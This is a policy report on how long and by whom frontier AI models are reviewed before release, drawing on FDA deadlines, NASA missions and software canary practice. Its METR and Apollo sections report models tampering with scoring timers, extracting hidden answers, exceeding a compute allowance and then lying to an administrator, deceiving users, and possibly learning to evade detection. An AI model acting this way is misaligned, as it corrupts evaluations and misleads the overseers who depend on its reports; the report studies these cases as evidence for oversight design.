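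Secrecy also gives large companies an unfair advantage, because a newcomer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

### Voluntary in name

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of similar treatment now makes the voluntary review compulsory in practice.

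The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the president, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that, without rules, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, and nobody outside would know. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and let companies challenge restrictions in court.

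Under this arrangement, a refusal would have force, as an FDA decision does, because the government has shown that it can delay a launch. But the process lacks the features that make an FDA decision fair. The developer doesn't know the criteria and has no clear way to appeal, and the public can't check whether officials treat every company alike. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a remedy based on export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption strength that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model without publishing the tests.

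### The American testing centre in November 2026

The argument that voluntary testing is enough depends on a capable tester. In the United States, the tester is a small division of the Commerce Department, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

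In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

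Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry, while others think a closer link to the president could bring it more influence and money. Even if the critics are wrong, the centre can't reassure the public that a model is safe if it publishes nothing.

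### Proposals to let the government refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for stronger rules. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law for companies above certain size thresholds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" of a model after outside experts assess it, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. The assessment would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements in September. Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules today, and wrote that public standards and independent checks should replace this system.

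Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarises several proposals in Congress for stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

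These are emergency brakes rather than gates, because a developer could release a model without approval and the official would have to find a reason to stop it. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but an official might learn of the danger too late, since even OpenAI didn't trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until the attack was over.

Senators discussed a broader bill in September. Developers would owe the public a duty of care, and the commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A federal power to block models could be worth more than the state laws it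 replaced, but only if officials were willing to use it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest, pausing advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that developers would then need the agency's permission to do such work. The agency would decide before the dangerous activity began, as the FDA does before a first human trial. It would also face every problem that Carpenter and Ezell describe, including how to define the work that needs a permit.

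Congress could also leave suspensions to a judge. Officials would have to present their evidence, and the developer could answer it, so a president would find it harder to punish a disfavoured company. But the judge would depend on expert witnesses and would need a way to issue a temporary order within hours. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. The president can also veto a bill.

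### Auditors, embedded evaluators and delegated certification

Several arrangements put outsiders into the review without giving a government agency the whole job.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited auditors | Private firms that meet official standards | The developer, unless a law gives the audit consequences | The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor |
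| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | The developer | The developer controls their access |
| Delegated certification | The developer's employees, acting for a public agency | The agency | The employees depend on the developer for their careers |

Accredited auditors could solve the shortage of government staff. In September, OpenAI backed two bills that California's legislature had passed. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer federal standards for assessors but that California could set the rules in the meantime.

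Accreditation alone doesn't make an auditor independent. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client could misreport even more easily.

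Embedded evaluators, such as the Apollo team at OpenAI, see more than an auditor who visits once a year. They can watch how staff handle a worrying result, and they may hear about problems that never reach a report. But they are there at the company's invitation, and the Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations altogether.

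Under delegated certification, a public agency makes the final decision but uses the company's own expertise, as American aviation regulators did with Boeing. This suits AI in one way, because the people who understand a new model best nearly all work for its developer. But the agency needs enough experts to notice when the company's employees are wrong, and CAISI could not currently do that.

The industry's own plan is a voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. It includes internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits and see that the company fixes any faults. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. When the signatories met officials again in December, they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls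 by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will hire its own auditor, and its own board will decide what to do about a bad report.

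## What is lost when review time is cut

An auditor, a public agency and a developer's own staff all need time to find out what a new model does. A review can get shorter without getting less thorough, because testing effort (the work involved, such as test runs and expert hours) is different from calendar time (the days between the start of the review and the decision). A thousand computers can do in an hour what one computer does in six weeks, so a developer can often test more in fewer days. But some parts of a review take days however many computers are available.

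Some harms take a long time to appear. If a drug damages the liver only after six months of use, a one-month trial will miss it even if the sponsor recruits ten times as many patients. An AI agent that runs continuously might likewise work well for five weeks and then act on an old instruction that no longer applies. Its developer can simulate those weeks in less time, but can't speed up changes in how people work with the agent. They may check everything it does at first and stop checking after a month.

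Independent replication, in which a second team checks a result with its own methods, is also hard to speed up. A developer can repeat its own test a thousand times in an afternoon, but any mistake in the test will recur in every run. The second team can work at the same time as the first, but it needs days or weeks to build its own tests, and longer if the two teams disagree and have to find out why.

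Testing and repair have to happen one after the other. Suppose that testing a model takes three days and retraining it to remove a fault takes five. Testing, repairing and testing again takes 11 days. If the developer buys enough computers to finish each round of tests in an hour, the cycle still takes about five days, and a repair that causes a new fault adds about five more. A manager with a launch date to meet may skip the last round of tests.

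Outside testers also need time to learn which instructions and tools bring out an unfamiliar system's abilities, and they use each discovery to decide what to try next. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work.

### A fault that appears once in 100,000 sessions

Suppose that in one session in 100,000, a chatbot gives its user instructions that could cause an injury. Testers who run 10,000 sessions have about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). In the first million sessions after launch, about ten users will get such instructions.

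More computers can greatly shorten the search for a rare fault. By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. If each session takes five minutes and 1,000 copies of the model run at once, the testers finish in 25 hours.

This works only if the simulated sessions resemble real ones. If the fault appears only when a user pastes in a particular kind of medical form, and the test writers didn't think of that, the testers could run a billion sessions without finding it. Somebody also has to recognise the fault. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one session in 1,000, the 300,000 sessions will produce about 300 false alarms and three real cases, and people will have to read them all.

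Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was large and useful, and computers made it quick. But a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would have had only about a 42% chance of appearing in the simulation.

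### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best evidence on rushed reviews comes from the FDA, because Congress gave it deadlines in 1992 and researchers can track what happened to the drugs it approved. By 2008, the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*.

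In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal by the company and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, challenged the paper's data and conclusion in the same journal.

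Carpenter returned to the question with Chattopadhyay and colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), which covers a longer period and first examines when FDA made its decisions. Once the six-month deadline was in place, priority drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The rate had fallen nearly twelvefold by the eighth month, and there was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

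The new analysis followed 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a black-box warning. The 2008 study also found that companies more often stopped selling some dosage forms of these drugs, but in the new analysis that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These ratios can sound more alarming than they are. If one in 100 drugs approved at other times is eventually withdrawn, 6.9 times the odds means about six or seven in 100 drugs approved near a deadline would be withdrawn.

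Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching drugs with similar known characteristics and by comparing the deadline approvals with drugs approved at the same point in the review before 1992. The association remained, although its size varied with the statistical method. They acknowledge that the FDA did not assign drugs to early or late approval at random, so some unmeasured difference could still be responsible.

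Their proposed explanation concerns the end of the review, when FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time for this work. A missed deadline is obvious at once and could cost the agency money, whereas a bad label may cause harm years later. So even after nine months of careful review, reviewers can make mistakes in the last month before the deadline.

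Regulators seem to rush even when no law sets the date. The United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea together issue nearly 19% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved just before a major holiday or the end of a month or year go on to have more reports of serious harm, even after allowing for the disease they treat. Regulators could hold some of these approvals for a second look before they take effect. An AI developer could do the same with any approval its reviewers give in the last days before a planned launch.

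### FDA's one-to-two-month reviews

In June 2025 the FDA announced a new kind of priority voucher meant to cut a review from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. It goes to companies whose products serve national goals, such as making more medicines in the United States. The companies send their manufacturing information and a draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application. Specialists from across the agency then discuss the case at a one-day meeting.

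Some of the time saved therefore comes from changing when the review is counted as starting, and some comes from reviewers talking to each other instead of passing documents along. Neither change necessarily makes the review worse, but a one-day meeting leaves little time for anyone to go away and check a doubt.

The first approval under the voucher programme, in December 2025, was for Augmentin XR, a version of a long-established antibiotic. FDA finished the review in about two months, but this was an easy test because doctors had known the drug's risks for decades. Nobody can tell yet whether the vouchers make approvals less safe. If 3% of ordinary drugs were eventually withdrawn and faster reviews doubled this to 6%, we would expect 1.2 withdrawals among 20 drugs instead of 0.6, and they might take years to happen.

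### "Faster, better, cheaper"

In the 1990s, NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted many small, quick missions in place of a few large ones, an approach he called "faster, better, cheaper". Howard McCurdy, who wrote a history of the approach, counted 16 missions, of which six failed.

The loss of Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 shows what can happen when engineers do not retest after a repair. Investigators concluded that the jolt of its legs unfolding had probably triggered the touchdown sensors, causing the software to switch off the engines about 40 metres up. Engineers had tested the legs before launch, but a wiring mistake hid the false signal, and they did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

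In 2000 David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the American government on space, asked when a mission becomes too fast and too cheap. He scored spacecraft for complexity, based on features such as mass, power and instruments, and compared the scores with the time and money available to build each spacecraft. Failures were concentrated among spacecraft that had too little time or money for their complexity, while simple ones could be built quickly and cheaply and still work.

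Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, called Bearden's work a pioneering effort but reported that its conclusions differed from the experience of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where two of them worked. Bearden had few failures to work with, and he knew which missions had failed when he built his index. Using the index to predict the result of a later mission would be a better test.

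NASA built the Mars Exploration Rovers in about three years, partly by reusing the airbag landing system from an earlier mission. The Space Review reported that they fell in a group of mostly successful missions with similar complexity and budgets, and quoted Bearden as saying the project was "very fast, but we think NASA funded it adequately". Both rovers landed safely in January 2004. NASA had planned for 90 days of work on the surface, and one of them lasted until 2018. A single correct forecast is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that money and existing knowledge can make up for some lost time.

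Speed can also be worth a higher failure rate. If a careful mission never fails but costs three times as much as a fast one, the budget for 16 fast missions pays for only five careful ones. Ten successes from the 16 fast missions would be twice as many. The National Academies' *Assessment of Mission Size Trade-offs for NASA's Earth and Space Science Missions* (2000) warned planners not to let speed or cost obscure deeper scientific questions, since some questions need a large spacecraft. NASA can still fly cheap missions with a high tolerance for risk because losing a probe mostly hurts its owner, while a dangerous AI model can harm others.

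### How long testers get with a new model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. It cited eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing nearly finished models.

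The sources were anonymous, and six months may not have been normal because GPT-4 was an unusually large step. But published records from 2025 also describe short review periods. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work on earlier versions of those models lasted 15 days.

METR has described what it could not do in such periods. When it tested o1-preview in 2024, the model did no better than the best public model, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities. With o3, METR had time to try only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected the model to score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively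 little time to test the company's*. An evaluation can underestimate a model because the testers have not yet learned to use it well.

Reading the results also takes time. In one of METR's tests, o3 had to make a piece of code run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing the timer so that the code appeared fast. More computers would have produced more attempts, which someone would then have had to check for cheating.

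Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute was also limited, because it received only an early version of the safeguards for o3 and o4-mini. Apollo Research found that both models sometimes deceived their users, though it considered them unlikely to cause catastrophic harm this way. In one test, a model raised its own computing allowance from 100 credits to 500 against instructions, then lied about it to an administrator. OpenAI suggested that examining the models' internal reasoning might help assess such risks further. Testers without access to that reasoning may learn little from an extra month.

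Access had improved by June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final version, another without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR still could not produce a reliable estimate, because Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

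| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |

To settle which figure was right, METR needed harder tasks that the model could not cheat on, and those take a long time to write. Running the same tasks more often would not have settled it. METR relied instead on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

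METR also explained that if a later model appeared to behave much better than Sol, ordinary pre-release tests could not rule out that it had only learned to avoid detection. Outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so. METR added that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, though this had not changed METR's findings. For both reasons, a longer review alone would not have made METR's work independent oversight.

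The table gives the time that testers had, where anyone has reported it, for OpenAI models from GPT-4 to Astra.

| Release | Model | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Six months, according to City AM | Safety testing |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | One week before release | METR's access to an earlier version |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | 15 days | METR's work on earlier versions |
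| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No length in METR's report | METR's work on the final version |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 27 days | From OpenAI's first public warning to release |

The figures measure different things, so they can't show a steady trend. The 27 days for Astra include work on safeguards and leave out any testing before the warning. To make reviews comparable, developers could publish three dates for each model: when outsiders first got access, when they received the final version, and when the company made its decision.

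### From 90 days to 30

The American government's voluntary review has a fixed limit of 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. President Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May 2026 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. One of BGR's managing directors called the 30-day limit "a minor win for the tech industry".

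The time limit affects how many of a developer's repairs officials can check. Suppose that officials need two weeks to learn how a model behaves, and that each repair and retest then takes eight days, as in the earlier example. A 14-day review leaves no time to check a repair, a 30-day review leaves time for two, and a 90-day review leaves time for nine. Officials who know the previous model well might need only a few days to learn the new one, so they could check more repairs in a review of any of these lengths.

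The 14 days that some companies wanted is about as long as METR spent on o3, which METR considered short. But even 30 days puts a company at a real disadvantage when its rivals release new models every few months. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to build the period into their launch plans and to warn customers of possible delays. A developer could reduce the delay by giving officials an early version while it finishes the model, but the officials would then have to check whether their findings still applied to the final version.

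### The case for shorter reviews

Developers have good reasons to think they need less time than they did in 2023. GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods, while Astra's could start from a large stock of existing tests. OpenAI ran regression tests, which repeat the tricks that got past earlier models. It also looked for new tricks with its latest automated attackers, which can try thousands of variations overnight. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined human testers with large-scale automated testing in what it called its most extensive evaluation period yet.

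Existing tests are most useful for finding faults that a new model shares with an old one, and less useful for examining whatever is new about it, such as Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought. A developer could therefore spend less time on abilities that have barely changed and save its slowest, most careful work for those that have changed more.

Developers can also keep testing after a limited release. In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI promised more safeguard tests while a small group had preview access. This carries the same risk as concurrency in weapons programmes, but only a few people are using the model if the tests find a serious fault.

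Delay can also lead to deaths. In the 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, drew attention to the "drug lag", the years Americans waited for medicines that British patients could already get. Deadlines shortened the wait. The average time for a new drug to get through FDA fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that faster access under the 1992 law and its renewal had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken no more than 56,000. Their estimate of the harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, but even if the harm were several times larger, it might not cancel the gain.

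This is consistent with the evidence that FDA made worse decisions just before its deadlines, because faster reviews can benefit patients overall even if a rushed final month harms some of them. As it cut review time, FDA also used industry fees to hire more reviewers, and its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

Slow reviews may also discourage companies from developing drugs. In a study summarised by the Mercatus Center, Anna Chorniy and three colleagues looked at drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that companies developed fewer drugs for diseases where FDA reviews took longer on average. Those diseases may simply be harder to treat, which would explain both the slow reviews and the smaller number of drugs.

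The harm from delaying an AI model is harder to estimate. A patient may have no other treatment, while a customer waiting for Astra can still use GPT-5.6 Sol and misses only the improvement between the two. That improvement could be large in cybersecurity. OpenAI argued in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, each week of delay leaves flaws in place that defenders could have fixed. But this is mainly a reason to give defenders early access, which a developer can do while it continues to review the model for general release.

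A simple model shows how long a review might last if its benefits are weighed against the cost of delay. Suppose that each fortnight of review halves the harm a product would do after launch, and that each fortnight of delay costs the public $1 million in lost benefits. If the product would do $10 million of harm without a review, the first fortnight prevents $5 million of it, the second $2.5 million, the third $1.25 million and the fourth about $0.6 million, so the review should stop after six weeks. If the product would do $1 billion of harm, a hundred times as much, the review should last 18 weeks, which is only three times as long.

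The result holds only if reviewers keep learning at a steady rate. Another fortnight prevents nothing if they only repeat tests the model has already passed. If they are waiting for an effect that is slow to appear, the first few fortnights may prevent nothing and the sixth may prevent a disaster, so a review that ends when results stop coming in would end too soon.

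## Continuous delivery as an alternative to formal gates

Many software companies release changes every day, so they have no review that lasts weeks. They practise continuous delivery, which means keeping software always ready for release and shipping many small changes through automated tests. They accept that some faults will reach users, and rely on noticing them quickly and undoing the changes that caused them.

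### How a change reaches users

Suppose an engineer at an online shop changes how the site calculates delivery charges. She edits a few dozen lines and commits them (adds them to the company's shared code). A colleague reads the change, and automated systems build the program and run thousands of tests on it. If it passes, a release tool installs the new version on a few servers and sends them perhaps 5% of customers' requests, while the other servers keep running the old version.

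Engineers call the small group the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. The tool compares the two versions over the same period, because a busy evening could otherwise make a good release look bad. If the new version is clearly worse, the tool rolls it back, returning everyone to the old one. If not, it gradually sends the new version more traffic.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a release that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If the company installed it everywhere, 20% of all requests would fail, but with a canary that receives 5% of requests, only 1% would. Google advises engineers to compare no more than about a dozen measures and to choose ones that reflect problems users would notice, because false alarms may otherwise lead staff to ignore the results. It also recommends running one trial at a time, so a company that releases 20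 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each.

Small changes make faults easier to find. If each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, a release that bundles 100 changes has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and engineers then have to search all 100. If engineers release the changes separately, they know at once which one to undo, although the number of faults stays the same.

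### What 50,000 requests can reveal

Suppose a chatbot service normally fails on 0.1% of requests and a faulty release raises this to 0.2%. In a trial of 50,000 requests, the old version would produce about 50 errors and the new one about 100. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 14, so engineers could be confident that something is wrong. If the service handles 100 million requests a day, a canary that receives 1% of the traffic will reach 50,000 requests in 72 minutes.

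Suppose the release also causes a grave harm once in 10 million requests. The expected number of cases in the trial is 0.005, so there is a 99.5% chance that none will appear. Full release would cause about ten cases a day. By the rule of three, engineers would have to watch 30 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That would take 30 days at 1% of the traffic, and the longer trial would cause three cases on average.

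Engineers would also have to recognise the harm. A failed request produces an error code, but when a chatbot helps someone plan a poisoning, the request looks like a success. Even so, real traffic, unlike simulated sessions, includes situations the test writers never thought of.

### Formal handoffs at Google

Software companies that release quickly can still have formal handoffs. At Google, a service's developers often run it themselves at first. They can ask site reliability engineers, who specialise in keeping services working, to take over, but these engineers do so only after a production readiness review.

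According to Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, one to three reliability engineers study the service using a checklist. They ask, for example, whether an update affects too much of the system at once and whether alarms cover every failure that users would see. They agree on improvements with the developers, help make them, and train the rest of their own team. The team then gradually takes over responsibility for the service, while the developers stay available for advice. The new operators therefore learn the service's limits as they take it over, as they should when a prototype goes into use.

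The process typically took six to nine months. In its simplest form, it covered services that were already public, so reviewers decided who would look after a service rather than whether anyone may use it. Google considered the late start the main weakness and began involving reliability engineers at the design stage. It also built shared platforms that already met many of the standards, so reviewers didn't have to check the same things for every service. This account is from an older edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company has since completely rewritten, so the details may have changed.

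Google also uses error budgets, which work more like gates. Managers set a target, such as 99.99% of requests succeeding, which allows 250 failures a day for a service that receives 2.5 million daily requests. The failures allowed over a quarter are the service's error budget. Developers can release changes while some of the budget remains, but if they use it up, releases stop while they make the service more reliable. Google's *Embracing Risk* notes that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches. As with a gate, the company sets the criterion in advance, and the developers don't measure their own failures. But stopping releases affects the next release, after users have already experienced the failures.

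An error budget also counts all failures equally. In Google's example of an app for storing contacts, if profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while people keep using the app. If the app shows one person's private contacts to another, Google would consider shutting it down completely. The problem is more serious for an AI developer, because one answer that helps somebody build a weapon outweighs a million good ones.

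### The evidence against approval boards

The best-known evidence that outside approval doesn't help comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a survey programme that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. In DevOps, the people who write software work closely with the people who run it. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) graded software teams on how often they released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, what share of changes harmed the service and needed fixing, and how quickly they restored service after a failure.

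The best teams released several times a day, and at most 15% of their changes failed. The lowest-performing group released less than once a month, and about half of its changes failed. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It explains that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier.

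Almost 1,000 people answered the survey that year. DORA recruited them through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably leans towards people who already know about DevOps. Respondents described their own organisations at one point in time, so the survey can't show that approval boards caused poor results. Google Cloud also sells the kind of computing service that DORA associates with good performance.

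The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of DORA's four measures are about speed. A team that has to wait for a board is more likely to count as a low performer even if the board does its job well. The result on failed changes is more informative, but organisations often add approvals after something has gone wrong, as DORA points out. If a board brought a failure-prone company back to the average, there would be no difference in the survey results and the board would seem useless. DORA counted failures such as outages and degraded service, so its results don't show whether a board can prevent a rare disaster.

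Company records give a partly independent check. FCA's *Implementing technology change*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Approval boards passed over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. These figures don't establish that the boards were ineffective, because major changes are riskier to begin with and teams may drop weak proposals before a board sees them, as drug companies do before FDA's final review.

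The FCA found fewer problems at firms that released smaller changes more often, which supports continuous delivery. It also found fewer problems at firms whose change governance had been in place for more than a year. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps had slightly more failures, but the FCA had only 23 firms in its main sample and drew no definite conclusion from that result.

The evidence is strongest against sending every change to a distant committee. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no link between this practice and better availability or fewer failures, but a strong link between effective change management and availability. Even DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague approve each change and that risky changes get extra scrutiny. It would still let boards have a say in important decisions that trade speed against business risk. Launching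 a frontier model is such a decision.

### When AI writes more of the code

Continuous delivery depends on tests and monitoring that can keep up with the rate of code changes, and AI coding tools increase that rate. In DORA's 2024 survey, every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in release stability, according to TechTarget.

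DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. AI adoption was now associated with faster delivery, but still with less stable releases. DORA had changed its method, so the effect sizes for the two years aren't comparable. Google Cloud suggests that more changes expose weak testing and slow feedback. This is plausible, but teams that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks in other ways.

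Later figures are less certain. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a personal blog post about a 2026 DORA report, says that incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) rose by 242% with AI adoption, while the report's model assumed that the share of failed changes rose only from 5% to 6%. These figures are too far apart to be measures of the same thing, though both point in the same direction as the 2025 survey.

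### The CrowdStrike update

The case for replacing gates with continuous delivery depends on changes being small, failures showing quickly, damage being limited, and rollback restoring the earlier state. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that met only some of these conditions. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

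The change was a small file of rules to help CrowdStrike's Falcon program recognise a type of attack. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. The new rules called for 21 pieces of input, and the program supplied only 20. An automatic checker should have rejected the file but had a fault. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

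The failure showed almost at once, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, because the company had sent the file to all its customers at the same time. Customers could stay a version or two behind on the Falcon program, but not on rule files, which had to arrive quickly to stop new attacks. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 8,500 machines, it would probably have found the fault within minutes.

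Withdrawing the file didn't restore the earlier state either. Many machines kept crashing at startup before they could download a correction, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Some companies needed days to recover. CrowdStrike later began releasing rule files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

The outage is a stronger argument for trials on a few machines than for approval boards, because a board would have seen a routine file that had passed its automatic check and might well have approved it.

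### Which parts of an AI service suit this method

A newly trained model is a large change. Programmers can read the differences between two versions of ordinary software, but training can alter billions of parameters at once, and nobody can work out from those parameters everything the model will do differently. A fault may appear in a subject the developer never meant to change.

Users of an AI service soon complain about outages, slow answers and needless refusals, but other failures can go unreported. A user who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain, and a security flaw in code the model wrote may stay hidden for months. Users may even like a fault, as with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

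Giving a new version to a small random group of users limits damage from accidents better than from deliberate misuse. If 1% of accounts get the new model, an attacker with 300 accounts has a 95% chance of getting it on at least one. A developer worried about misuse has good reason to start with trusted users instead, as OpenAI did for Astra's advanced cyber functions, although Google wants a canary to be representative of all users. But trusted users don't behave like attackers, so a trial with them is weak evidence of how well the safeguards will hold.

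Rollback works best for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch everyone to the previous version. But switching back doesn't restore records the model deleted or make a secret it revealed private again. A developer can't roll back published weights at all.

Safeguards and prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) are much easier to change. If somebody discovers a trick that gets past a filter, the developer can block it within hours instead of leaving the gap open until a monthly committee meets. But mistakes are harder to notice when a change loosens a safeguard than when it tightens one. Legitimate users will complain about an overly strict filter, and the developer can relax it again, but a filter that is too loose may permit a harm so rare that a trial of 50,000 requests would almost certainly miss it.

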